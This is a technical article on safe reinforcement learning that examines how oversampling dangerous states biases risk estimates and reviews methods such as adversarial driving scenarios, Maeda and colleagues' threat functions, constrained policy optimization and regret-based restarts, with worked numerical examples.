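The bound λε assumes an accurate fear model, and balanced batches produce one that overstates the danger. Suppose that states of a certain kind lead to a catastrophe with probability r. If training draws dangerous examples k times as often as it should relative to safe ones, the ratio of dangerous to safe examples changes from r : (1 − r) to kr : (1 − r). A classifier that fits these data perfectly will predict

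r′ = kr / (kr + 1 − r)

The predicted odds are k times too high.

| True risk | Predicted risk at k = 10 | Predicted risk at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.92 |

At k = 100 and λ = 40, a state with a true risk of 0.001 carries a penalty of 3.6 instead of 0.04, in a game where no step earns more than 1.

This happens because the program chooses examples by what happened next. Choosing them by their distance from an obstacle would not have this effect.

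Inflating the predictions keeps individual states in the correct order of risk, but it can put actions in the wrong order. Suppose one action always leads to a state with a risk of 0.006, while another leads with equal probability to a state with no risk or one with a risk of 0.02, an average of 0.01. The first action is safer. But at k = 100, its predicted risk is 0.38 and the second action's averages 0.34, so a cautious agent picks the second, more dangerous action.

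If the engineer knows k, the correction is

r = r′ / [r′ + k(1 − r′)]

With intrinsic fear, k can be calculated from the number of states that have gone into each store. If 1% of them are dangerous, batches that are half dangerous and half safe states make k equal to 99. As the agent improves, k rises. Once only 0.1% of the stored states are dangerous, k is 999, and the prediction for a state with a true risk of 0.001 has risen from 0.09 to 0.5, although the state is no more dangerous. Lipton and colleagues used the output of F without correcting for this. Their second theorem allows for errors in F, but assumes that the training examples come from the states the agent visits, in their natural proportions.

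The formula cannot correct for changes in the dangerous examples themselves. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested it on SMOTE, a common technique that creates artificial examples of a rare class by interpolating between real ones. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after it. The formula is exact when the engineer only discards safe examples at random, but SMOTE also changes what the dangerous examples look like. A simulator does the same if its accidents differ in kind from real ones. The danger store has a similar flaw, because it keeps states from early in training that may have been dangerous only because the agent was still unskilled.

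An engineer who does not know k can adjust the predictions to match outcomes in a separate set of natural data. *Platt scaling* does this by fitting an S-shaped curve. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, found that the method might be appropriate only if it could also have corrected a model trained on the full, unbalanced data. Fitting any curve requires enough catastrophes in the natural data.

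### What extra danger costs in ordinary traffic

In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on routine performance directly, using simulated driving. They took 480 nine-second traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, trained driving policies on 382 and tested them on the other 98. They ran each test in ordinary traffic and again in adversarial versions, in which a program had rerouted another vehicle to threaten the policy's car.

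One group of policies trained only on the recorded scenes. Another trained with CAT, an earlier method that picks paths for the other vehicle that are likely to cause a collision. Mei and colleagues argue that such methods often create unavoidable crashes, so the policy receives a large penalty whatever it does and learns only to drive timidly. They therefore adjusted the scene generator to favor scenes that a rule-based expert driver could survive. Their full method also predicts the current policy's chance of success in each scene and samples scenes in proportion to its chance of failure, so a scene with a 20% chance of success comes up four times as often as one with an 80% chance. None of these methods uses importance weights.

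| Training scenes | Crash rate, ordinary | Route completion, ordinary | Crash rate, adversarial | Route completion, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| CAT | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 67.7% |
| Survivable adversarial scenes | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% |
| Survivable scenes, sampled by predicted failure | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% | 71.7% |

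Here, the full method reduced crashes in ordinary traffic by more than a third compared with training on recorded scenes alone, and its cars also got further along their routes. Part of the gain may come from variety rather than danger, since 382 short scenes are not many to learn driving from and every adversarial version adds a new one. A policy that crashes in 12% of ordinary nine-second scenes is also far from safe enough for real roads, and oversampling could do more harm to a policy that already drives well.

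The evidence that unavoidable crashes cause timid driving is weaker. The expert could survive 96% of the generated scenes before the adjustment. The resulting drop in ordinary crashes, from 16.0% to 14.8%, is smaller than the variation between training runs. The expert also knows where every other vehicle will go, so a normal driver may be unable to survive some of the scenes that the expert survives.

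An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025), did find timid driving. It used the same simulator and source of traffic data. One of the policies it compared was trained against vehicles that followed simple rules for causing a collision. In adversarial tests, this policy crashed in 33% of scenes, compared with 44% for a policy trained on recorded traffic. But it drove about a third more slowly, and its route completion was 50% instead of 62%. The policy trained with CAT also drove more slowly and completed less of its routes than the one trained on recorded traffic, whereas CAT improved completion in the 2026 study.

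Nie and colleagues' own generator, SAGE, lets the engineer set how aggressive the other vehicle is. Training starts with realistic behaviour, and both the aggression and the share of adversarial scenes increase gradually. The resulting policy crashed in 31% of the adversarial scenes, with a route completion of 69% and no loss of speed. They report that it also had the best overall results in replayed ordinary traffic. *Adv-BMT* (2025) describes a simpler safeguard of adding exactly one collision scene for each recorded scene, so that half of the training scenes remain ordinary.

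The adversarial crash rates also depend on which program generated the test. The policy trained with CAT crashed in 30% of CAT's scenes and 39% of the rule-based generator's. The policy trained on rule-based scenes crashed in 29% of rule-based scenes and 35% of CAT's.

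## 2019–2021: learning danger before reward

In most of the methods described so far, the agent learns about reward and danger from the same simulated runs, so making accidents common also changes what it learns about reward. Maeda and colleagues, most of them at the Tokyo company Preferred Networks, divided learning into two stages. In the *reconnaissance* stage, the agent ignores reward and learns how dangerous each action is. In the *planning* stage, it learns to collect as much reward as it can using only actions judged safe in the first stage.

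### Threat and secure actions

The danger of an action depends on what the robot does next. Driving towards an obstacle does no harm if the robot then turns away. To give each action a definite level of danger, Maeda and colleagues choose a *baseline policy*, η, and assume that the robot follows it from the next step onwards. The *threat function* is the expected future danger under this assumption:

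D_η(s,a) = E[d₁ + βd₂ + β²d₃ + …]

The robot starts in state s, takes action a and then follows η. The danger of the first step is d₁, that of the second is d₂, and so on to the end of the run. The factor β, between 0 and 1, discounts later danger just as γ discounts later reward. The threat function is therefore the equivalent of Q(s,a) for danger instead of reward.

The method has four steps:

1. The engineer obtains a baseline policy, either by training one to minimise threat or by writing a simple rule.
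2. The program estimates the threat of every action in every state under this baseline.
3. It classes an action as *secure* if its threat is at most x, however much of the run is left.
4. It trains the agent to collect reward. In a state with secure actions, the agent may choose any of them. In a state with none, it must take the action with the lowest threat.

Training a baseline is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with danger in place of reward. A safer baseline lowers the threats and so makes more actions secure, but the program does not have to find the safest possible policy.

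The agent needs the fallback in step 4 because obstacles move at random and can leave it without a secure action. It has nothing to decide in such states, so Maeda and colleagues leave them out of the planning problem. If the agent passes through several of them before it reaches a state with secure actions, the planner treats the whole detour as a single move. They define the reward for this move to cover only the action that led to the detour. A planner that follows this definition literally would miss any reward or penalty during the detour, and its value estimates would be wrong wherever detours are common.

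The threat function doesn't depend on the reward, so an engineer can reuse it when the robot gets a new task with the same dangers. Maeda and colleagues say the closest method to theirs is a 2018 one by Maxime Bouton and colleagues. Bouton's method also restricts the agent to actions with a high enough chance of staying safe, but it states the safety requirement in a formal logic instead of as a limit on expected danger.

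### Checking safety once instead of at every update

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which improves a safe policy in small steps, has to assess danger again at each one. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, explain that the obvious approach would be to search near the current policy for the one with the most reward that still meets the limit. But the program would then need to know the danger of policies that it has not yet run. They replaced this search with an approximation that uses only data from the current policy, πₖ:

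maximise E[A_r(s,a)] subject to J_d(πₖ) + E[A_d(s,a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ c

J_d(πₖ) is the total danger of the current policy. A_r(s,a) and A_d(s,a) are the extra reward and danger from taking action a in state s, compared with what the current policy usually does there. The averages are over the states the current policy visits and the actions the new policy would take in them. A second constraint keeps the new policy within a small distance δ of the current one. According to *CSPO* (2026), in practice the program treats reward and danger as linear near the current policy, and it can follow the boundary of the danger constraint once it gets there.

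The new policy visits slightly different states from the old one, so the approximation can let danger rise above the limit. Achiam and colleagues proved that the excess is at most

√(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average extra danger, positive or negative, that the new policy's choices bring in any single state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the excess could be as large as 14. This is no help to an engineer who wants at most 0.1 collisions per run. The figure is a worst case, and CPO did keep to its constraints in their simulated locomotion tasks. They also derived an update that never exceeds the limit, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

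If the danger is a rare catastrophe, each policy update needs either a very large batch of runs to estimate J_d(πₖ) or new event probabilities in the simulator, chosen to suit the changed policy.

Lyapunov methods also re-estimate danger as the policy changes. Engineers use Lyapunov functions, which assign a number to each state, to prove that a system remains stable. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) constructed such functions for danger, turning one limit on the danger of a whole run into linear constraints on the choices in individual states. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) extended the approach to tasks with continuous actions, which the first algorithms could not easily handle.

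Maeda and colleagues say their threat function is mathematically close to the Lyapunov function. According to them, a Lyapunov method calculates at each update how much risk the agent can safely take in each state. An exact answer requires knowing the probabilities of all moves and solving a linear program with as many dimensions as there are states, while an approximate answer may allow unsafe policies. The threat function also takes many samples to estimate, but the program estimates it only once because its baseline never changes.

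Researchers have continued to develop both approaches. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) redefines the distance between policies so that the region CPO would search contains only safe ones. In *A Two-Phase Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Finding the Safe Policy Space*, Westley and Rens (2025) learn which policies are safe before training for the task. In a pole-balancing test, their method broke the constraints less often than a standard deep Q-network. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (e4)* uses separate constrained problems for exploring, collecting reward and escaping.

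### When secure actions add up to an unsafe policy

A secure action is safe only if the baseline policy takes over on the next step. The reward-seeking agent follows a different policy and can take one secure action after another without handing over to the baseline.

Suppose a robot crosses a hall in 100 steps. It can use a busy lane, where it has a 1% chance of crashing on each step, or a slower empty lane with no risk. The baseline policy moves to the empty lane at once and stays there. One more step in the busy lane has a threat of 0.01, because the threat is calculated as if the robot will leave the lane right after that step.

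If the engineer wants a crash probability of at most 0.1 per run and also sets x to 0.1, the busy lane is secure at every step. A robot that earns reward for speed will stay in that lane for the whole run and crash in 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of its runs. The threat function contains no error in this example, but its values are based on next actions that the robot never takes.

The threshold x therefore has to be much lower than the limit c. Maeda and colleagues calculated how much lower by comparing a policy π, which follows the rules in step 4, with the baseline. Let e(s,a) be the extra danger if the robot continues with π instead of η after taking action a:

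e(s,a) = D_π(s,a) − D_η(s,a)

The danger of the first step is the same in both cases and cancels out. In the next state s′, let a′ be the action that π chooses and b′ the one that η would choose. Then

e(s,a) = β E[e(s′,a′) + D_η(s′,a′) − D_η(s′,b′)]

The last two terms give the change in threat when π makes one more choice before η takes over. If s′ has secure actions, a′ is one of them and has a threat of at most x. The threat of b′ cannot be negative, so the change is at most x. If s′ has no secure action, a′ is the action with the lowest threat, so the change is zero or less.

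The same reasoning applies to every later step. The choice at step t adds at most βᵗx, and the first action has a threat of at most x if it is secure. Over a run of T steps, this gives

D_π ≤ x(1 + Σβᵗ)

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1. To keep the total at or below c, the engineer sets

x = c/(1 + Σβᵗ)

For c = 0.1, T = 100 and β = 0.99, the bracket is about 63.4 and x is about 0.0016.

This calculation limits discounted danger, in which a crash on step 70 counts only half as much as one on the first step. A robot with a constant risk that exactly meets a discounted limit of 0.1 would crash about 16 times in 100 runs. An engineer who wants to limit the probability of an accident can use another version of the threat function:

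D_η(s,a) = E[d₁ + (1 − d₁) D_η(s′,b′)]

Here d₁ is 1 if the first step causes an accident and 0 otherwise. The robot either has an accident now or survives and faces the threat of the next step. The probability of surviving replaces β in the proof, and since it cannot exceed 1, the engineer can safely use 1 instead. The threshold is then c/T, or 0.001 in the example. This is close to the highest threshold that would work, since in a busy lane with a risk of 0.001 per step, the robot would crash in 9.5% of runs, just under the limit.

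| Steps in a run | Threshold for discounted danger (β = 0.99) | Threshold for accident probability | Clean rollouts to show that an action's accident probability is below the threshold (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0105 | 0.01 | 300 |
| 100 | 0.0016 | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 30,000 |

*All thresholds are for c = 0.1.*

The bound applies separately to each starting state with a secure action, so it rules out a policy that meets the limit on average but crashes half the time from one starting state. It also holds for every policy that follows the rules, including a half-trained one that picks secure actions at random. Maeda and colleagues note that the planning stage doesn't need a simulator, so a real robot could in principle learn its task while staying within the limit, though a limit of 0.1 per run still allows ten crashes in 100 training runs.

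### What the caution costs

The threshold is set for a robot that takes the most dangerous secure action at every step, and it is no looser for a robot that needs to take only a few risks. If the robot in the hall needed the busy lane for five steps to get past a blockage, it would crash in about 5% of runs, half the limit. But the threat of each of those steps is 0.01, ten times the threshold, so the method forbids them and the robot has to wait or turn back. Maeda and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not find the policy with the most reward.

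An engineer can recover some of this reward if the agent mostly behaves like the baseline. Each choice adds to the bound at most x times the *total variation distance* between π and η, which is 0 if they choose every action with the same probability and 1 if they never choose the same one. If this distance is at most 0.1 in every state, the threshold for 100 steps rises from 0.001 to 0.1/(1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 0.009. But an agent that stays this close to a cautious baseline may not collect much reward.

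The proof would also work with a different threshold at each step, as long as the thresholds add up to c after discounting. With β = 1, the engineer could allow threats of 0.01 on ten steps and none on the other 90. The robot could then use the busy lane for its five steps, but the engineer would have to know in advance roughly when it will need the lane.

The baseline also has to be much safer than the final policy. To meet a limit of 0.1 over 100 steps, the robot's first action must have a threat of at most 0.001. This means that if the robot takes that action and then follows the baseline, it can crash in at most one run in a thousand, which is 100 times less often than the limit permits. If no first action is that safe, the proof still gives a weaker bound. For example, if the lowest initial threat is 0.05, the total chance of a crash is at most 0.05 plus 0.001 for each of the other 99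 steps, or about 0.15.

### Choosing where the runs start

A threshold of 0.001 makes the reconnaissance stage a rare-event problem. Showing that one action in one state is secure would take about 3,000 rollouts without an accident, and there are far too many states to test each one separately. The program therefore has to learn from accidents in some states and generalise to others, which requires many accidents.

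Maeda and colleagues did not mention favouring dangerous starting states in their 2019 preprint. In the 2021 version, which added Yi Ouyang and Prabhat Nagarajan as authors, they oversampled rare, dangerous events while training the threat function. Oversampling could mean starting runs close to danger or raising the odds of an accident, but only the second requires importance weights.

Start-state sampling needs no weights because each threat applies to a particular state and action. Suppose the program fits an estimate F(s,a) by minimising its average squared error over the starting states:

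Σ q(s) [F(s,a) − D_η(s,a)]²

Here q(s) is the share of runs that start in state s. If F can take any value in each state, then for any q the sum is smallest when F equals D_η in every state where q(s) is above zero.

For example, a robot might have a threat of 0.2 when it is close to an obstacle and 0.001 when it is far away. In natural use, it is close to an obstacle in 1% of the states it visits. If half the simulated runs start close to an obstacle, the average danger over all runs rises from about 0.003 to about 0.1. The method never uses this average, which would be far too high as an estimate of natural danger. It uses the separate figures of 0.2 and 0.001, which stay the same because the simulator changes only where the runs start.

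Lipton and colleagues' balanced batches exaggerate the danger of individual states. Start-state sampling avoids this because the program chooses each state before the outcome is known.

The agent learns about reward in the planning stage, from runs with natural starting states and natural odds. Apart from the detours described above, its value estimates therefore need no correction, however many accidents the reconnaissance stage simulated. The policy must obey the threat function, but the engineer does not have to train it in an artificially dangerous world. In the earlier choice between ridge and valley, for instance, the agent would take the ridge if the ridge's natural threat were below x, and would estimate its value using the natural frequency of gusts.

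The choice of starting states still matters with a neural network, however, because a network cannot fit every state perfectly and makes its smallest errors where it has the most data. A network that could give only one answer for both distances in the example would predict 0.1 with balanced starts and 0.003 with natural ones. The first figure is about 100 times too high far from obstacles, and the second is nearly 70 times too low close to them. Real networks are far more flexible, but training on dangerous starts can still make them less accurate in ordinary states.

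Small errors matter because the threshold is so low. If the estimates can be off by 0.001, an action that looks secure may have a threat of 0.002, which doubles the bound for the whole run from 0.1 to 0.2.

Runs that start right beside an obstacle produce the most crashes, but the network can learn that these states are unsafe from only a few of them. It needs to be accurate where the threat is close to 0.001, and crashes are rare there. One solution is to start near the danger and work outwards. Suppose a robot at some distance from an obstacle has a 1% chance of drifting close to it, and a 10% chance of crashing once it is close. Estimating the resulting threat of 0.001 to within 10% takes about 100,000 runs from the distant state. Estimating the two parts separately takes about 20,000 runs from the distant state to measure how often the robot drifts close, and 2,000 from the close state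 to measure how often it then crashes. Temporal-difference learning combines estimates in this way. The runs from the close state must begin with the speeds and headings that a drifting robot would have, unless the threat function accounts for them.

### Dangers that can occur anywhere

Starting near an obstacle makes crashes common because the danger depends on where the robot is, but some dangers are equally likely everywhere. Suppose the steering motor seizes once in a million steps, and this always wrecks the robot. No ordinary starting state makes the failure more frequent. The probability of a failure in a run of 100 steps is about 0.0001, and estimating it to within 10% takes about a million runs if failures occur at their natural rate.

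The engineer has to make failures more likely in the simulator instead. If the simulator makes the motor seize once in 100 steps, about 63% of runs end in a wreck, and each wreck needs an importance weight between 0.0001 and 0.00027, depending on how long the robot lasted. About 70 runs are then enough. Unlike in the earlier example with gusts, the weights stay within a narrow range because the first failure ends the run. As with REASA, the engineer has to know the true failure rate.

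If the robot can survive a seized motor, the engineer can combine the two techniques. Runs that start with the motor already seized need no weights, and the program can learn from them which actions are still safe, but not how often the motor seizes.

Such a background risk can also make the method unusable. Suppose the limit is one accident in 1,000 runs of 100 steps, which sets the threshold at 0.001/100, or 0.00001. The motor alone would wreck the robot in only one run in 10,000, well within the limit, but this gives every action at the start of a run a threat of 0.0001, ten times the threshold. No action is secure, so the robot always has to take the action with the lowest threat and can never seek reward.

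### One obstacle at a time

In a room with eight moving obstacles, the threat depends on the positions, speeds and directions of all eight. Maeda and colleagues simplified this by calculating the threat of each obstacle separately, in a simulated room that contains only the robot and that obstacle. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

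D(s,a) ≤ D₁(s,a) + D₂(s,a) + … + D_N(s,a)

where Dₙ is the probability of a collision with obstacle n. If each of eight obstacles has a threat of 0.01, the total is at most 0.08. If the eight collisions were independent, it would be 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 0.077.

The sum overstates the probability of a collision more when the threats are larger. Eight threats of 0.2 add up to 1.6, which is impossible for a probability, while the true figure for independent collisions is 0.83. Close to the threshold, the difference is negligible. If eight equal threats total 0.001, each is 0.000125, and the sum is less than 0.1% too high.

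Calculating each threat in a room with a single obstacle requires independence, although adding the resulting probabilities does not. Maeda and colleagues assume that the obstacles move independently of one another, given the robot's own state, and that the baseline policy chooses actions without looking at the obstacles. If two obstacles could bounce off each other, simulating each one alone would give the wrong probabilities for both. If the baseline dodged one obstacle, it might move into the path of another, and no single-obstacle simulation would include that crash. These assumptions do not restrict the reward-seeking agent, which can see every obstacle.

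The 2021 version includes an approximate form of the method that, according to Maeda and colleagues, can make the reconnaissance stage much easier. Splitting the room by obstacle certainly does this, because the network needs to learn about only one obstacle and the engineer can easily start runs with that obstacle close to the robot. The same threat function then works for any number of obstacles of the same kind. A wall can be treated as a row of stationary obstacles, but a robot that hits it may touch several neighbouring points, and the sum then counts one crash several times.

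A baseline that cannot detect obstacles will also hit things that a sensible policy would avoid, so it gives many actions a higher threat than they should have and leaves the agent fewer secure ones. It is less likely to meet the proof's condition on the first action, too. For the rooms with obstacles in their 2019 experiments, Maeda and colleagues used a baseline that steers and changes speed at random. They described it as "not necessarily safe" and did not show that it met the condition, so the evidence that the resulting policies are safe comes from the test results, not the proof.

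## What the reconnaissance experiments showed

In their 2019 experiments, Maeda and colleagues used a random baseline policy in Jam, a room with eight moving obstacles, and Circuit, a race track. At each step, the robot keeps its heading with probability 0.6 and turns left or right with probability 0.2 each. It holds, raises or lowers its speed with the same respective probabilities.

### A billion short rollouts

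Because the baseline never changes, a neural network can learn the threat function from examples with known answers. Maeda and colleagues simulated the robot with a single randomly placed obstacle and recorded how often the two collided. They drew 100,000 starting states and ran 10,000 five-step rollouts from each, a billion in total. One network learned to predict collisions with a moving obstacle, and another with a fixed point. Each network has 15 outputs, one per action. To judge an action in the full task, the program adds up the predictions for all the obstacles and wall points.

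In five steps, the robot can travel at most 0.5 units and a moving obstacle at most 0.3. Both have a radius of 0.1, so they can collide within five steps only if their centres start less than 1 unit apart. The room is 3 units wide. If the program placed the robot and the obstacle independently in an area of that size, about three quarters of the starting states were too far apart for a collision, and all 10,000 rollouts from each of those states would have ended safely. Starting every run within reach of the obstacle would have given about four times as many useful starting states for the same simulation time.

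Even 10,000 rollouts per state may be too few near the threshold. If the program divided them equally among the 15 possible first actions, each action had about 670 rollouts. For an action with a threat of 0.001, about half of all batches of that size contain no collision. The network reduces some of this noise because it learns from many similar states.

### The tasks and the competing methods

In Circuit, the robot has 200 steps, roughly enough for one lap. It earns 1,250 points for a lap, and loses 200 for a collision with the wall and 1 for each step it stands still. In the third task, Point Gather, the agent collects two apples worth 10 points each in a field with ten bombs.

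Maeda and colleagues compared their method with three others:

- *Model predictive control* simulates the next few steps before every move. Their version rules out actions that look unsafe, takes the one with the highest reward among the rest, and repeats the search at the next step.
- Penalised deep Q-learning, with a penalty λ for danger, uses the same learning program as the planning stage of the reconnaissance method, so the main difference between the two is how they handle danger.
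- Constrained policy optimization, described earlier, appears only in the learning curves.

The learning curves average ten training runs per method. In Jam and Circuit, the reconnaissance method had the lowest crash rate throughout training and the highest reward through almost all of it. Its crash rate was low early in training because it was restricted to secure actions.

### Results in Jam and Circuit

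The tables show average reward, with the crash rate in brackets. The agents trained with eight obstacles in Jam and on the original track in Circuit.

| Method in Jam | 3 obstacles | 8 obstacles | 15 obstacles | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 78.2 (0) | 69.1 (0) | 33.0 (0.02) | 1.2 |
| Predictive control, 2 steps | 47.5 (0.33) | 21.3 (0.59) | −2.5 (0.80) | 2.8 |
| Predictive control, 3 steps | 77.5 (0.05) | 65.3 (0.20) | 36.6 (0.45) | 285 |
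| Penalised learner, λ = 5 | 77.2 (0.04) | 47.1 (0.38) | 16.5 (0.66) | 0.4 |
| Penalised learner, λ = 500 | 4.4 (0.17) | −1.0 (0.24) | −16.8 (0.51) | 0.4 |

| Method in Circuit | Original track | Narrowed track | Circular track | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 1,439 (0) | 377 (0) | 130 (0) | 1.0 |
| Predictive control, 4 steps | 1,055 (0.35) | 959 (0.55) | 351 (0) | 36.5 |
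| Penalised learner, λ = 0 | 1,432 (0.05) | −151 (1.00) | −189 (1.00) | 0.9 |
| Penalised learner, λ = 200 | 933 (0.40) | −145 (0.99) | −171 (1.00) | 0.9 |

In Jam with eight obstacles, the reconnaissance method had the highest average reward and no crashes. Its lead over three-step predictive control comes entirely from the 50-point penalty for a collision. If no run had more than one collision, predictive control earned about 75 points per run before penalties, compared with 69 for the reconnaissance method. With 15 obstacles, the figures are about 59 and 34. The reconnaissance method therefore made less progress towards the exit but rarely hit anything.

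Predictive control took nearly three seconds for each decision in Jam because it searches again at every step. Looking three steps ahead instead of two multiplied the time by about 100. The number of action sequences grows only 15-fold, so the movements of the obstacles probably account for the rest. Maeda and colleagues could not complete a longer search in a reasonable time. The reconnaissance method does most of its simulation in advance, and the 1.2 seconds does not include those billion rollouts. Predictive control might need less computation overall for an engineer who needs only a few runs, but it is too slow for a robot that has to react quickly.

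On the narrowed track, the reconnaissance method avoided crashes by covering little ground. Its 377 points correspond to less than half a lap, even if the robot stood still for much of the time. Predictive control scored 959 but crashed in 55% of runs. Assuming one collision per crashed run, the penalty for a collision would have to be about 1,260 points, as much as a whole lap earns, for the reconnaissance method to score higher. The method may be so cautious because it counts the same crash at several wall points, since the robot is close to many of them at once on a narrow track. On the circular track, predictive control also avoided every crash and scored 351 points to the reconnaissance method's 130.

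The penalised learner crashed in nearly every run on the unfamiliar tracks. According to Maeda and colleagues, it could not adapt because it had no information about where the walls were. The threat function received the wall positions, so this comparison reflects the value of that information as well as of the method. On the original track, where both could learn the route, the penalised learner with λ = 0 came within seven points of the reconnaissance method and crashed in 5% of runs.

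On the original track, a larger λ raised the crash rate from 5% to 40%, when it should have made the learner more careful. This suggests that training with the large penalty went wrong. Maeda and colleagues tried three values of λ in each task, but their tables give only the smallest and the largest. A well-tuned penalty could have been a stronger baseline.

In Point Gather, the penalised learner earned more reward than the reconnaissance method, though its crash rate was about 0.8.

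### Why a crash rate of zero is weak evidence

Maeda and colleagues do not say how many test runs they used to calculate the crash rates. All six rates for three-step and four-step predictive control are multiples of 0.05, which would fit 20 runs each. Rates such as 0.99 and 0.02 for the faster methods would fit 100 runs. If the reconnaissance method completed 100 runs without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as 3%, by the 3/n rule. With 15 obstacles, two crashes in 100 runs would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%.

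On these assumptions, the difference in crash rates in Jam with eight obstacles is still convincing, because four crashes in 20 runs against none in 100 would be very unlikely if the true rates were equal. With three obstacles, predictive control would have crashed once in 20 runs, which could easily be chance. Neither result comes close to showing that a policy crashes less than once in a thousand runs.

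The proof does not fill this gap, because it requires a safe baseline. Even if the random baseline crashed only once in 1,000 steps, no action at the start of a 100-step run would meet the 0.001 threshold calculated earlier.

The five-step rollouts avoid this problem by leaving out everything that happens later. An obstacle too far away to reach the robot within five steps has a threat of zero, however badly the baseline drives. This makes a random baseline usable, but the proof requires the threat to cover the whole run, and it no longer does.

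Limiting the five-step threat to at most x still gives some protection. The chance of a crash on the next step is then also at most x, since that step is one of the five. Over a run of T steps, the probability that secure actions cause a crash is therefore at most Tx, provided the network's predictions are accurate. The remaining danger comes from states with no secure action. The robot could drive into a gap between obstacles that looks safe for five steps and then closes, and the calculation does not limit how often this happens.

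Five steps may be long enough to avoid walls, because a robot at its top speed of 0.1 can slow down by 0.02 per step and stop in five. Stopping does not protect it from moving obstacles, so the low crash rates in Jam are more informative than those in Circuit. They show that a short-range warning combined with a learned policy worked well in a crowded room. But Maeda and colleagues do not give the values of c or x for these experiments, so readers cannot check whether the policies met a particular limit.

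The comparisons don't show how much oversampling dangerous states contributed, because all the competing methods also differ from the reconnaissance method in other ways. In the abstract of the 2021 version, which added preferential sampling, Maeda and colleagues report that the method works better than classical approaches in several tasks, but they give no figures and mention no comparison with and without such sampling. One could measure its effect by training two threat functions with the same number of simulated steps, one from ordinary starting states and one from dangerous ones, and comparing their errors near the threshold.

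### Restarting where the agent could do better

Later researchers have paid more attention to which states to start simulations from. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, start training runs where the current policy falls furthest short of the performance that seems possible. Their method, RARE, keeps an archive of visited states. A state can enter the archive because the agent has rarely seen similar states, or because the network's value estimates before and after it are inconsistent.

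After every 10,000 training runs, the program tests the policy from each archived state and each ordinary starting state. It then calculates the *regret*:

regret(s) = E_best(s) − E_π(s)

E_π(s) is the probability that the current policy reaches the goal from state s. E_best(s) is the highest probability measured in earlier tests from similar states, or 1 if there were no such tests. The program can use average reward instead of the probability of reaching the goal.

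Suppose the agent succeeds in 35% of runs from a narrow passage, where the best earlier policy managed 40%, and in 50% of runs from a wide bend, where the best earlier policy managed 90%. The regret is 0.05 for the passage and 0.4 for the bend. A rule based on failures alone would favour the passage, even though there is little left to learn there. RARE adds a minimum priority of 0.2 to each regret, so it starts 2.4 times as many runs at the bend as in the passage. It also gives ordinary starting states extra weight while the agent is still poor at the original task, and keeps a minimum weight on them later so the agent does not forget that task.

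A second version of RARE starts half the runs from archived states, chosen without regard to regret. It instead trains the network more often on experience from high-regret starting states.

Gros and colleagues tested both versions on Racetrack, in which a car must cross a grid to a goal line without hitting a wall. Attempts to accelerate fail in a quarter or half of all steps, depending on the map. On one map, an ordinary deep Q-network reached the goal with probability 0.5. Go-Explore, which restarts from the states it has visited least, reached it with probability 0.65, and RARE with probability 0.74. RARE also did better on two larger maps and about as well as the others on a simpler one. In a grid world with moving obstacles and a door, neither of the two ordinary Q-learning programs found the goal. Go-Explore did, but less reliably than RARE.

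To test the regret rule separately, they built a map with an area where even a perfect driver often fails. A version of the program that used failure rates instead of regret spent too much of its training there and did worse overall. This supports the rule, though they designed the map to show its effect. Their averages leave out all training attempts where the agent never reached the goal, so they don't show how often a method fails completely.

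RARE used more simulation than the programs it was compared with. During training, it estimates each probability of success to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, which takes nearly 400 runs per state when the probability is near one half. The archive on the map called Maze holds 151 states, so one round of tests could take about 58,000 runs, compared with the 10,000 training runs between rounds. The ordinary Q-learning programs had the same number of training runs but no such tests. Some of RARE's advantage might disappear if they were trained for longer, to match its total simulation time.

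Gros and colleagues measured the final scores from the original starting states, so the scores reflect performance under ordinary conditions. The scores are accurate to within 0.01, which is precise enough to separate 0.65 from 0.74 but too coarse to check a crash limit of one in a thousand, which is ten times smaller than that margin. They also measure only the probability of reaching the goal, which does not distinguish a crash from a run that took too long.

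### Finding dangerous states that the agent will really meet

A designer who chooses a robot's dangerous starting states at random may include some that it would never reach and miss others that it will. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes a recovery policy that takes over when a learning robot gets into trouble. The policy trained for 3 million to 10 million steps per robot, from starting positions randomised to imitate the failures of an unskilled learner. It usually restored the balance of both a running robot and a four-legged one from these positions. But in real use the learner could also put the robot face down, a position the designer's starts never included. A high success rate on chosen starts can therefore overstate how well the policy will work in practice.

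Driving into danger gives more realistic starting states because the car arrives with a speed and heading that driving can produce, but the drive also uses simulation time. *Safety with Agency* (2025) uses this approach to train a safety filter for racing cars, which corrects a driver's dangerous inputs. Starting with a stationary car on an empty stretch of track provides little useful data, because the car is safe as long as it does not move. The simulated car therefore drives through a warm-up phase first. The program may end this phase early when the car comes close enough to another car, so that training can begin in the dangerous state.

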